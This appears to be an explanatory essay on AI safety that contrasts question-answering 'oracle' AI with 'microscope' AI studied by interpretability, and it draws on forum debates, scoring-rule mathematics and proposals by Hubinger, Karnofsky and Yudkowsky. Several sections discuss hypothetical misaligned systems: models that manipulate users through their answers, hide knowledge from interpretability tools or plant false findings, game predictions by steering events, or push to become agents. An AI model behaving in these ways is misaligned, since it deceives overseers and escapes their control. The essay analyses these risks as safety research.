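# Incentives for question-answering AI and for models built for human inspection

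## The question and the two kinds of system

People can get knowledge from an AI system either by asking it questions or by studying the inside of the trained model to work out what it has learned. Writers on AI safety call a system an oracle when it is useful for its answers, and a microscope when it is useful for what people find by inspecting it. Both ideas come from a wish to benefit from a very capable system without letting it act freely in the world. But an oracle has to produce good answers, so its developers have to reward good answers somehow, and some researchers see a danger in that reward. The question of whether a microscope can do without such a reward goes back to a short exchange in November 2019.

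The exchange took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, described how Olah thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. He thought that people worried about AI had accepted too quickly that somebody must build systems that act. Instead, one could train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and let people decide what to do with the findings.

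Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it like an oracle, entering a sentence and getting back a translation. The microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the network must contain to translate. A linguist might use it to try to find out how the network represents grammatical gender, or which languages it treats as similar, without translating anything. Olah confirmed in the comments that the post described his views well. He credited the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

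Ofer, a commenter under evhub's post, asked what made a microscope safer than an oracle, and whether it was perhaps a smaller model or one with some other restriction. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, answered that an oracle receives a question and produces an answer, while a microscope observes a situation and builds an internal model of it, which people extract by looking inside. On this account, oracles "must somehow be incentivized to give useful answers", whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah called this description eloquent and said it matched his own reasons.

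Ofer disagreed, replying that a microscope also has to get its knowledge from training, for example from training to predict the next word of a text. He said such a model will also appear to have an incentive to give useful answers, in this case to the question of which word comes next. As he understood it, a microscope differs from other models only in what researchers do with it after training. In the next comment, Gurkenglas argued that a microscope is useful even when its developers have failed to give it the goals they wanted, but did not dispute that it needs training.

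### Oracles, microscopes, agents and predictors

"Oracle" is the older term. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reserves it for superintelligent systems. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition is more useful today because it sets no minimum level of intelligence, so it covers a translation program or a chatbot as well as a hypothetical superintelligence.

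An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the effects it expects them to have. A simple example is a chess program that searches for moves leading to mate. A predictor is a model that has learned in training only to assign probabilities to data or events. LessWrong describes it as a system that takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over possible future data.

Agents and predictors are easy to confuse because a good predictor has to know a lot about agents. A model that forecasts elections, for example, must represent what candidates want and how they will try to get it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that honestly predicts how agents will behave and what their actions will lead to from one that is itself an agent and makes predictions in order to influence what happens. Both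 systems could contain the same information about deception, but only the agent would use it to deceive.

The four words describe different aspects of a system. "Predictor" describes how developers trained it, "agent" describes how it selects what it does, and "oracle" and "microscope" describe how people use it. The same model can therefore fit several of them. A language model trained only on text is a predictor. It becomes an oracle when somebody types a question into it and a microscope when somebody maps its internal structure. If it turned out to pick its words for their effect on the reader, it would also be an agent, whatever its developers had intended.

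### How training works

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. They start out random, so the output is random too. To improve the parameters, developers need a measure of error, called the loss, and a procedure for lowering it.

The standard procedure is gradient descent. For each parameter, a computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in whichever directions bring the loss down:

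θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η is the step size. The computer repeats this update on fresh batches of data.

A language model's loss usually comes from predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Developers feed the model the beginning of an existing passage and compare its probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows. The text already contains the correct word, so nobody has to mark the model's answers. Suppose the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, after the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. An update that raises the probability to 0.7 lowers the loss to about 0.36.

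A model cannot get the loss on that sentence very low with grammar alone. It also needs the fact about France, and over a large enough body of text it needs many facts and regularities about subjects such as chemistry, law and how people behave when they are angry. The information that builds up in the parameters this way is the model's world model. Gurkenglas wrote that microscopes "cannot help but understand", by which he presumably meant that understanding is a by-product of lowering the loss.

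Reinforcement learning works without a ready-made answer. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human evaluators judge the model's answers, and the reward reflects what they prefer. In next-word prediction, the correct word is fixed in advance and no output can change it, whereas in reinforcement learning the score depends on what the output leads to, even if that is only the impression it makes on an evaluator. Bengio and colleagues object to reinforcement learning because it rewards outputs for their downstream effects on what evaluators prefer.

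Developers normally train chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, they train a model to predict a large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further on chosen or rewarded answers until it responds helpfully to questions. Without this second stage, a model that receives a question may well continue with three more, since lists of questions are common in text. A present-day oracle has therefore usually gone through a round of training that a microscope could skip, because someone who only wants to look inside a model can stop after pretraining. This difference gives Gurkenglas's contrast some practical support, but it doesn't answer Ofer's point about pretraining itself.

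### Why the prediction loss favours honest probabilities

Statisticians have long known how to reward forecasters so that they expect the highest reward for reporting the probabilities they believe. The usual loss for language models is a reward scheme of this kind.

A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that scores a forecaster for reporting the probabilities q when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probabilities p cannot expect a higher score by reporting anything other than p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states both conditions and adds that the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. It also notes that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the loss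 in the example about Paris, so a model that lowers its prediction loss raises its logarithmic score.

For an event that either happens or does not, the claim takes a few lines to check. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The function curves downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the result in a similar way.

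Take an event with a probability of 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.611. A forecaster who exaggerates and reports 0.9 scores higher when the event happens, but much lower in the 30% of cases when it does not. The expected score is then 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.765, which is 0.154 lower than for the honest report. Even the honest report has an expected score below zero because the event is uncertain, and no forecaster can improve on −0.611 without better information.

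Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, without the logarithm. The honest report of 0.7 would then score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 would score 0.7, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Human approval isn't guaranteed to be proper either. If evaluators like confident answers, or answers that agree with them, training on their approval encourages such answers.

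*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports the criticism that the logarithmic score has no lower bound, so the penalty for one confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. It also discusses alternatives such as the Brier score, which uses squared differences. But the logarithmic score is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to the word that actually came up, and it is the one widely used for language models.

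*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up the effect of a proper rule with the old saying "honesty is the best policy". For AI systems, the saying needs two qualifications. First, the probabilities in pretraining are about which word comes next in a text that people wrote. If 70% of the passages that open in a certain way go on to repeat a popular mistake, the best-scoring model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. This is an honest forecast of the text, but it is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Second, the proof treats p as fixed while q varies. If the report can change the probability of the event, the derivation above no longer applies, and a forecaster may be able to score better by making the world easier to predict.

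### Three meanings of "incentive"

Ofer and Gurkenglas both called systems "incentivized". The word can mean at least three things in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

"Incentive" can mean the training signal, the loss or reward that training uses to change a model's parameters. In this sense, every trained model has been subject to an incentive, including microscopes, and Ofer is plainly right.

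It can also mean a learned goal, an outcome that the trained model works towards. A training signal does not automatically produce one. A factory that discards inaccurate thermometers selects strongly for accuracy, but the thermometers it sells have no goal of being accurate. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced animals that want food, company and shelter. Selecting for results may therefore produce a goal or not, and any goal it produces may differ from what was selected for. Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, and they warn that the system's stated outputs may not reveal it.

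An informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, shows how easily the two are confused. As LessWrong summarises it, an oracle could believe many things, few of them correct, so something must select the correct beliefs. That selection is an optimization process with correct beliefs as its goal. Since more computing power would help to reach the goal, the oracle might turn all matter within reach into computers. The first half of the argument holds for any predictor, because training does select for correct predictions. The second half requires the trained model to have correct beliefs as its own goal and to plan for them, which selection alone does not establish. A model may still turn out this way, but showing that it does would take a further argument or an experiment.

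The third meaning is a causal route by which a system could raise its score by influencing the world. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a case that needs no advanced AI. A program that recommends news has to predict what users will click on. It can score better by learning more about its users, but also by making recommendations that drive away the users who are hard to predict, or that change people's tastes until they become predictable. This route exists whether or not any program takes it, and Krueger and colleagues distinguish three terms. An incentive is "present" to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" to a learner that would come to show the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way.

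They tested the difference with a deliberately small prediction problem. A learner has to predict two random quantities, both with an average of zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. The experimenters added a hidden link between the two. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one quantity, the other loses all its randomness at the next step and becomes easy to predict. This wrong prediction increases the loss now but can reduce it by more at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make the wrong prediction, because each update responds only to the loss at the current step.

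The experimenters then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Now learners often did exploit the link. The outer loop compares scores at the end of an interval, by which time a learner that has tampered with the problem looks better than its honest rivals. The loss function was the same in both versions. A toy with two random numbers says little about how often large models would behave like this, but it does show that one cannot read off from the loss alone which incentives a training procedure will act on. One also has to know what the procedure compares and when. (*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour (2020)* offers a way of finding such routes on paper, with diagrams that show which variables an agent has an incentive to control.)

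Once these meanings are separated, the 2019 exchange looks less like a direct disagreement. Ofer was talking about the training signal. Gurkenglas seems to have been thinking of a system that may already have its own goals, since his second comment considers what attack such a system might devise and how to keep it from aiming that attack at humanity. Such a system would need a reason to cooperate before it gave a useful answer, but he hoped its parameters could be read without its cooperation. Steven Byrnes, another commenter under evhub's post, thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that it does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. His concern comes closest to the question of causal routes, and all three views could be right at once.

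### Four positions and three questions of fact

Four positions have grown up around the question, and they often differ in which kind of incentive they are about.

- Only answering systems need an incentive. A microscope acquires its world model in the course of training and people take the knowledge from there, whereas an oracle must also be disposed to state what it knows. This is Gurkenglas's view, and Olah endorsed it.
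- Oracles and microscopes come out of the same training and differ only in what people do with the model afterwards. On this view, which is Ofer's, inspecting a model instead of questioning it does not make up for an unsafe training procedure.
- Answers do need an incentive, and careful design can make that incentive safe. The main difficulty is performative prediction, where a forecast changes the chance of the very event it is about, and the remedy is to arrange the scoring so that a system gains nothing by steering events.
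- Training must never select answers for their effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues take this position in their proposal for a "Scientist AI", built around a predictor whose training takes no account of what its outputs bring about.

The positions also rest on different expectations about how trained models behave, so clearer definitions will not settle the choice between them. If a model that knows something will generally say it when asked, the need for microscopes is much less urgent. If it often will not, a great deal depends on whether people can read useful knowledge out of a large network, because a microscope is useless if they can't. And if training on prediction alone can give a model goals, neither stopping after pretraining nor declining to ask it questions is enough to make it safe.

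## The view that only answering systems need an incentive

Gurkenglas's claim makes most sense for a system that isn't trying to help. Suppose a very capable model has worked out what causes some disease but has no goal of helping patients or its operators. It is useless or worse as an oracle, because it may withhold the answer or say whatever serves its own ends. But it could still be valuable as a microscope, since its parameters contain the knowledge whatever its goals are. Gurkenglas thought a microscope could be useful without alignment, meaning without the goals its developers intended.

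The reason he gave was that a world model is a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning something that helps with nearly any other goal, as money does for people with quite different plans. He left most of the argument unstated, but it seems to run like this:

1. Doing well at almost any hard task requires a world model.
2. The world model forms whether or not the system cares about its users.
3. People can extract it without the system's cooperation.
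4. So a microscope can be useful even if it is not aligned.

An oracle also needs a tendency to report the information it has, and Gurkenglas presumably thought only an extra incentive in training would produce that tendency. Whether he was right is an empirical question.

Steven Byrnes strengthened the case by pointing out that an oracle's training objective creates the user interface along with the knowledge, so training also shapes the sentences people read. He thought developers should build the interface themselves, separately from training, and interpretability tools applied to a world model seemed to him about as good an option as any. Training would then push the model towards accurate predictions without adjusting what the tools display to make it more pleasing or persuasive.

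Olah agreed with Gurkenglas's short description of oracles and microscopes, but not necessarily with everything Gurkenglas built on it. He also had a narrower kind of system in mind than Gurkenglas, whose argument would apply to any system with goals. Olah wanted to inspect predictors, and he told Ofer that agents produced by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data.

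### Where the idea came from

Olah had been working towards the microscope for years. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), he studied how a network represents data in its inner layers. A layer may describe each input with hundreds of numbers, so he used a technique that reduces them to a two-dimensional map while keeping similar inputs close together. One map showed how a network trained to predict which words appear in each English Wikipedia article represented a random sample of those articles. A few broad topics, including sports, music and films, took up much of the map. The size of the sports region surprised Olah until he considered how many athletes, teams and tournaments have their own articles.

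He compared the network to a telescope. Astronomers learn something about a telescope by looking through it, but they learn much more about the stars. In the same way, he wrote, "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on".

Another of Olah's examples fits Gurkenglas's phrase "cannot help but understand" especially well. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each word. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives a direction, and one can look for the words that lie furthest along it. In embeddings based on Wikipedia, Olah found that words at the masculine end tended to concern the military, leadership and sport, while those at the feminine end concerned childbirth, romance, healthcare and entertainment. The model had learned how a culture writes about men and women from patterns in how people use words, although nobody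 had trained it to report on this. Olah hoped that sociologists could use the method.

In a less encouraging case from the same essay, Olah mapped the internal representations of whole sentences in a network that translated English into French. The first word of each sentence dominated the map, though he had expected to see something about the sentences' meaning. He suggested that the representations might emphasise the information needed for the network's next step, which was to produce the first word of the translation. The map taught him something about the network but very little about English or French.

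In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, whom Olah credited as influences, approached the idea from software design. They described the oracle as a way of outsourcing thought, in which a person hands over a problem and gets back a solution. They were more interested in software that gives people new concepts to think with. Their main example was a font design tool. Its model had learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the image's 4,096 pixels. To find how the model represents boldness, the tool averages these numbers separately for some bold fonts and some non-bold fonts, then takes the difference. A designer can then add a little of this difference to any font.

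When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down to keep the small enclosed space at the top open, as professional designers do to make the letter legible. Simply thickening the lines would fill that space. No programmer wrote this rule into the software, but Carter and Nielsen conceded that it was "merely implicit in the model", so a person still has to notice it and put it into words. They hoped that later systems would find ways to make such principles explicit. The tool is only partly a microscope, because its user changes the model's internal numbers but judges the result by looking at finished letters.

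### How far the premises hold

The premise that hard tasks require a world model is plausible, but how much of the world the model covers depends on the task. The font model represents serifs and crossbars but nothing about medicine. A system might also do well with a large collection of shortcuts that never form a coherent picture of anything. Gurkenglas offered no evidence that this can't happen, and the question is still open. His reason for the premise, that a world model helps a system reach its goals, also implies that the system has goals, and people then have to worry about what they are. A less worrying reason for a predictor to build a world model is that knowledge of the world lowers the prediction loss.

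The best-supported premise is that the world model forms whether or not the system cares about its users. Gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss, and the embeddings came to reflect cultural patterns without any such care being involved. However, the world model is primarily a model of the data. Carter and Nielsen mention models of faces in which adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. Someone who found this connection in the model would learn something true about the photographs that might be false of people in general. Users of a microscope would therefore have to check its findings against other evidence, much as they would check an oracle's answers.

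This view depends most on people being able to extract knowledge from a model without its cooperation, and how much they can extract has to be tested by experiment. Olah, who was unusually optimistic about this, thought that with enough work people could translate a network into code they understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed evhub's post, was less convinced. He noted that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

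The tools may also work well on ordinary models but fail on one that is actively trying to deceive them. evhub excluded such systems when he explained how inspection could catch faults before release. Yet on Gurkenglas's argument, inspection has the most to offer when a system won't help, since a willing one could simply be an oracle. If the system is hostile, it might hide what it knows or leave false findings for researchers to discover. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are not disposed to give useful answers but have no reason to resist inspection. A plain predictor may well be such a system, provided that training on prediction has not given it goals of its own.

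### Telling the system almost nothing

Gurkenglas did consider a system that plans attacks on people. His answer was to let people read as much as they could out of the system while giving it almost no information about them. Manipulating someone usually takes some knowledge of them. A model trained only on an abstract game, unlike one trained on the internet, would have no data on which arguments people fall for or how their computers work, so it could not tailor an attack to humanity.

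As an extreme case, he imagined finding the abstract game with the shortest description that still takes general intelligence to solve. He tentatively suggested Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules. Developers would build a general intelligence to solve the game, then study its "inner optimizers", the parts of the trained system that search for good solutions. The aim would be to learn about AI design, and nobody would need to use the system's moves.

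Gurkenglas accepted that such a system might infer that somebody was studying it to learn about AI design. It might even deduce our laws of physics, if those are the simplest laws under which anyone would try this. But in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the same laws produce many branches with different histories, and he argued that the system could not deduce which branch it was in. It would presumably not know the particulars of human history and psychology. He also proposed that the program summarising the findings should examine the system from a random perspective, so that an attack could not be tailored to that program either.

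Byrnes doubted that the system would stay so ignorant, since it could probably learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm. His main objection was that a system that knows nothing about the universe might be safer but would be "dramatically less useful", because it would not understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease, for example. This seems right, and the problem goes beyond Nomic. To learn about Alzheimer's, a model needs data about human brains and how they age, and it would also learn about humans from that data.

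Gurkenglas could reply that he only wanted to learn about AI design from this system. That would answer the objection for Nomic, but it gives up most of what made microscopes attractive. Olah wanted to inspect a model to learn about the subject of its data, and for a model of Nomic that subject is only Nomic.

A compromise would be to let the system learn about nature but not about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes such a proposal, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it considers nothing else. Without detailed models of human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people, and it might still help to cure major illnesses. Hubinger warned that the model could still create other models that consider more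 than its permitted subjects. It also could not help with research on aligning AI with people, since it must not think about people. STEM AI shares Gurkenglas's restriction on information, but it is not a microscope, because it is useful for the solutions it produces.

### Microscope AI as a worked-out proposal

Hubinger's overview also gives a specific procedure for using microscope AI. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model does not optimize, meaning that it does not itself search for outputs or plans that do well by some objective. People then use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and base their decisions on this knowledge. Gurkenglas would have built the Nomic system to study its inner optimizers, whereas Hubinger's developers would stop if they found one.

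Hubinger judged each of the eleven proposals on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has "outer alignment" if people would like a model that actually pursued the training objective. He thought microscope AI probably lacks outer alignment in the limit of perfect prediction, because of an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano about an idealised predictor that weighs every possible program and favours the simple ones. Some of those programs could contain agents that predict accurately for a while in order to influence people later. No computer can run this predictor, though, and Hubinger thought practical approximations might be completely fine. The check for optimization could also prevent the problem if it works.

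"Inner alignment" ordinarily asks whether training produces a model that tries to achieve the objective its developers chose. The question is different for a microscope, because its developers don't want the model to try to achieve anything. Hubinger counted this as a major benefit, since it avoids many of the hardest problems of giving a system the right goals. But he was unsure whether one can separate optimization from modelling at all. For example, a model that predicts the moves of chess grandmasters well has to identify strong moves, which probably involves some search. Hubinger thought the same was likely of any world model that can tell which action would be best for a given agent in a given situation. Developers would have to exclude questions about the best action, answer them without optimization, or make them safe in some other way. Even if the distinction is sound in theory,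 their tools would have to detect the search before the model became deceptive.

The chess example suggests that a ban on all optimization would be too strict. The model searches in order to predict the players, not to achieve something in the world. If developers halted training whenever they found any search, they might lose much of what they could learn from a model about people, companies and animals, since all of these pursue aims. To allow some searches, developers would need tools that show what each search is for, which is harder than detecting a search.

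"Training competitiveness" is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead. Hubinger was fairly optimistic about the first step, training a powerful predictor, and cited GPT-2, an early language model, as evidence that this would be competitive. His view has held up well, since developers now build their chatbots on much larger predictors. He left open how much work it would take to extract what such models have learned.

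### Competing with agents

Hubinger's biggest doubt concerned "performance competitiveness", whether the finished product can do the work people want from advanced AI. A microscope only improves human understanding, so somebody still has to act. This rules out tasks that need fine motor control. Microscopes also make little sense for large numbers of small decisions, where hiring a person for each one would cost too much. They are better suited to a small number of important decisions, and Hubinger's examples were running a company and doing AI research. Hubinger added that customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate with one. The company is the more convincing example, because AI research also involves a great deal of routine programming and experimentation that an agent could do faster. Hubinger also suggested that microscopes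 might teach people how to build other systems safely, and those systems could then do the tasks that microscopes can't.

According to evhub, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and he mostly accepted the writer Gwern's case for the advantages of agents over passive tools. Olah ranked microscopes last in importance among four ways interpretability could make AI safer. He put most of his hope in the other three: auditing models before release, designing them with a real understanding of how they work, and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers.

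evhub had not quite given up hope that researchers might turn away from agents. Even if they did not, he thought microscopes could have a temporary role. If interpretability tools were very good and the largest group of AI developers had a strong lead over the next, that group could perhaps rely on microscopes for quite some time, maybe long enough to work out how to align agents.

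## The view that both are trained alike and differ only in use

Ofer's reply to Gurkenglas starts from the fact that a model must be trained before anyone can inspect it. Training gives the model its knowledge and its ability to answer at the same time. A model that "cannot help but understand" its data must also predict them well, since the understanding forms only because it improves the predictions.

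Predicting the next word even resembles an exam. The model is asked which word comes next, it answers with a list of probabilities, and the loss is its grade. So Ofer had good grounds for saying, in a comment on evhub's post, that a microscope AI also seems to have an incentive to give useful answers.

Google Translate, the example meant to show how microscopes differ from oracles, fits Ofer's view rather well. Its developers trained the network to translate, which is an oracle's job, and the linguist would inspect the same network. The choice between using it to translate and studying its grammar comes after training.

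Ofer showed only that an oracle and a microscope can be trained the same way, not that they always are. Developers who just want to inspect a model can leave out post-training, which can change what a model says when asked. They might also choose a training method because it makes the model easier to inspect.

### Inspecting a model that learned to act

After Olah told Ofer that agents trained by reinforcement learning pose a wider range of accident risks, another commenter wondered whether anything prevented people from using such models as microscopes. Presumably one could train an agent, never run it again, and study what it had learned.

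The idea of a microscope is compatible with this view. Strong Go programs learn largely by playing against themselves, and in his review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan suggested looking inside them for the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of Go for which mathematicians have a satisfactory theory. Somebody could search a program's parameters for that theory without playing a game, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had found out whether it was there.

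Olah's concern still applies under this suggestion, because some of the risk comes before the inspection. An agent has to try things out to learn, and if it learns in the real world, it can do damage there. evhub added that more agentic set-ups seem much more prone to "mesa-optimization", where the trained model searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly one its developers never chose. Switching the agent off after training stops it from acting, but the objective would still be in the parameters people are trying to read. So a microscope made from an agent is possible but riskier than one made from a predictor, and the training procedure may matter more than whether people ask the model questions or inspect it.

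### One model, three uses

Take a language model fresh from pretraining and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is". The model first turns the sentence into long lists of internal numbers, called activations, and then turns these into probabilities for the next word:

h = g(x), p = softmax(Wh)

Here x is the text and h is the activations in the last layer. The function g and the table of numbers W are made up of the model's parameters. Multiplying h by W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

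Someone who reads the probabilities gets p itself, which in this invented example is 0.8 for Canberra, 0.15 for Sydney and 0.05 for everything else. They can see that Canberra is the model's most likely answer and that Sydney still has a substantial probability.

Someone who asks for an answer usually gets a single word, drawn at random according to p. Three questioners in twenty will read "Sydney", with no sign that it is wrong. For a longer answer, a program adds the drawn word to the text and runs the model again. After drawing "Sydney", the model has to continue a text that already calls Sydney the capital, and it may well explain why. In pretraining the earlier words came from people, but here they come from the model. The program could instead always take the most likely word, which would give the right answer every time but hide the 0.15 probability of "Sydney".

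Someone who inspects the model works with h, the activations of earlier layers, or the parameters. They might run the model on this sentence and on similar sentences about a hundred other countries, record the activations, and look for a pattern that links each country to its capital. They don't need the model's answers for this. If they found a pattern, they could check whether it connects Australia to Canberra or to Sydney. This takes far more work than reading a word, and they could misinterpret the pattern.

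The parameters and their training history are the same in all three uses, and so are the activations whenever the input is the same. If training has given the model a mistaken picture of Australia, or a goal of its own, changing the use does not remove it. But the three people receive different information and must do different amounts of work to interpret it. Only the second use feeds the model's output back in as its next input. A language model needs this loop to write a paragraph or to carry out a plan with several steps.

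### What changes in deployment

The differences grow once a model leaves the laboratory, even if its parameters stay the same.

An oracle's answers may reach millions of people who cannot check them, while a microscope's findings go first to a few specialists who expect mistakes. Gwern (2016) warned in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system's answers less as they use and trust it more. A large audience also changes the world by acting on what it reads. Google Maps only suggests routes, but traffic shifts because so many drivers follow them. When each driver takes the route that looks quickest, adding a road can even slow everyone down, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

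The number of queries matters because even a rare failure will happen often if a model answers enough questions. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerously wrong. Researchers who run a model 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing one, while a service that gives 100 million answers a day produces about a hundred. Users also try things that no developer thought of, sometimes on purpose. A microscope may process just as many sentences, since researchers often need activations for a lot of text, but nobody acts on what the model would have answered.

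An oracle's answers can also end up in later training data, because people post them online and developers train new models on text from the web. So although a model cannot change the words it has to predict in its own pretraining, it can change them for later models. If an oracle repeats a mistake often enough, its successor has to predict that mistake to score well. Researchers also publish what they find with a microscope, so its errors could spread the same way, though presumably in much smaller numbers.

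User approval matters most for Ofer's argument. If developers retrain a model on ratings or clicks, the way people use it becomes part of how it learns, and an oracle no longer shares its training with a microscope. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to choosing it by reinforcement learning, and expects systems that learn from users' rewards to deliver more relevant results. (Bengio and colleagues would forbid this kind of feedback altogether.)

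A microscope has much the same weakness as an oracle that learns from approval if it is trained on what people see when they inspect it. Olah and his co-authors once proposed that people could use interpretability tools to judge how a model reaches its decisions, then train it on those judgements. In a passage that evhub quotes, they warned that this optimizes the model to look the way people want in the interface and might end with the model fooling them.

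Finally, developers can connect a model's outputs to other software, so that text a person would otherwise read as an answer becomes an action when a program executes it. Under *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post by Steven Byrnes, a commenter asked about an assistant like Siri that could call a hospital as well as report the weather. Byrnes replied that it would definitely be an agent. On the stricter definition, an agent must choose actions for their expected effects, and a phone connection doesn't show this because the software may simply match words to commands. But the connection does remove the person who would otherwise decide whether to make the call. Microscopes can lose this safeguard too, because evhub allowed that people might use a microscope's insights to guide actions automatically.

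### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an advanced AI need not act. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, which wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that are good for people. Karnofsky thought this approach was very dangerous because even a small error in the goals could be catastrophic. He criticised the institute for neglecting a safer option he called "tool" AI.

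Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one for the user to accept or reject. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in most or all modern software, and so could choose to build the tool. A tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, since neither step is an instruction to make P as large as possible in the world.

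This is close to Ofer's point, but Karnofsky drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. The calculation is the same in both programs, and the safety comes from leaving the decision to a person.

Karnofsky also answered three objections he had often heard. Some people thought advanced AI would emerge from a program that rewrites itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a better tool. Others said a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that the tool could take its existing data, D, as given and recommend collecting more. A third group expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky doubted that anyone in such a hurry would stop to apply a theory of safe goals, so he thought security measures against reckless developers would do more good.

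### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year, focusing on the step where the tool shows its result to the user. Google Maps does this by drawing a line on a map. But suppose a tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and no expert can verify it. The developers will then want explanations that people can follow. To find a good one, the tool may have to predict how the reader would react to each candidate explanation and choose the one that scores best.

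A question-answering system's incentives depend on how it scores its possible answers. If it scores them by their consequences, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth. Yudkowsky thought that scoring them by the accuracy of the user's beliefs wasn't simple either, because the system would still be choosing its words for their effect on the user's mind, which already makes it an agent in that respect.

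He also doubted that the calculation could be as simple as Karnofsky made it sound. Researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. To outdo people at problems like this, a tool would have to invent new methods and write its own code. He also did not accept that software usually leaves decisions to people. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for anyone to approve them.

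Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a tool that searches for the best explanation, but weaker against one whose programmers fixed the display in advance. An interface built separately from training, as Byrnes proposed, could have a fixed display. Such a display may show people results they cannot understand, which is also the main difficulty with microscopes.

Karnofsky later came to take AI risk much more seriously. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had initially assumed the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry, and had considered the tool-agent distinction a good candidate for one. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. This removed one of his reasons for reassurance, but it doesn't show that the distinction is wrong.

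### The pressure to build agents

A tool could undermine its own restrictions by giving good advice. The post *Tools want to become agents* considers a case where someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan might be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom if it accurately estimated its own usefulness.

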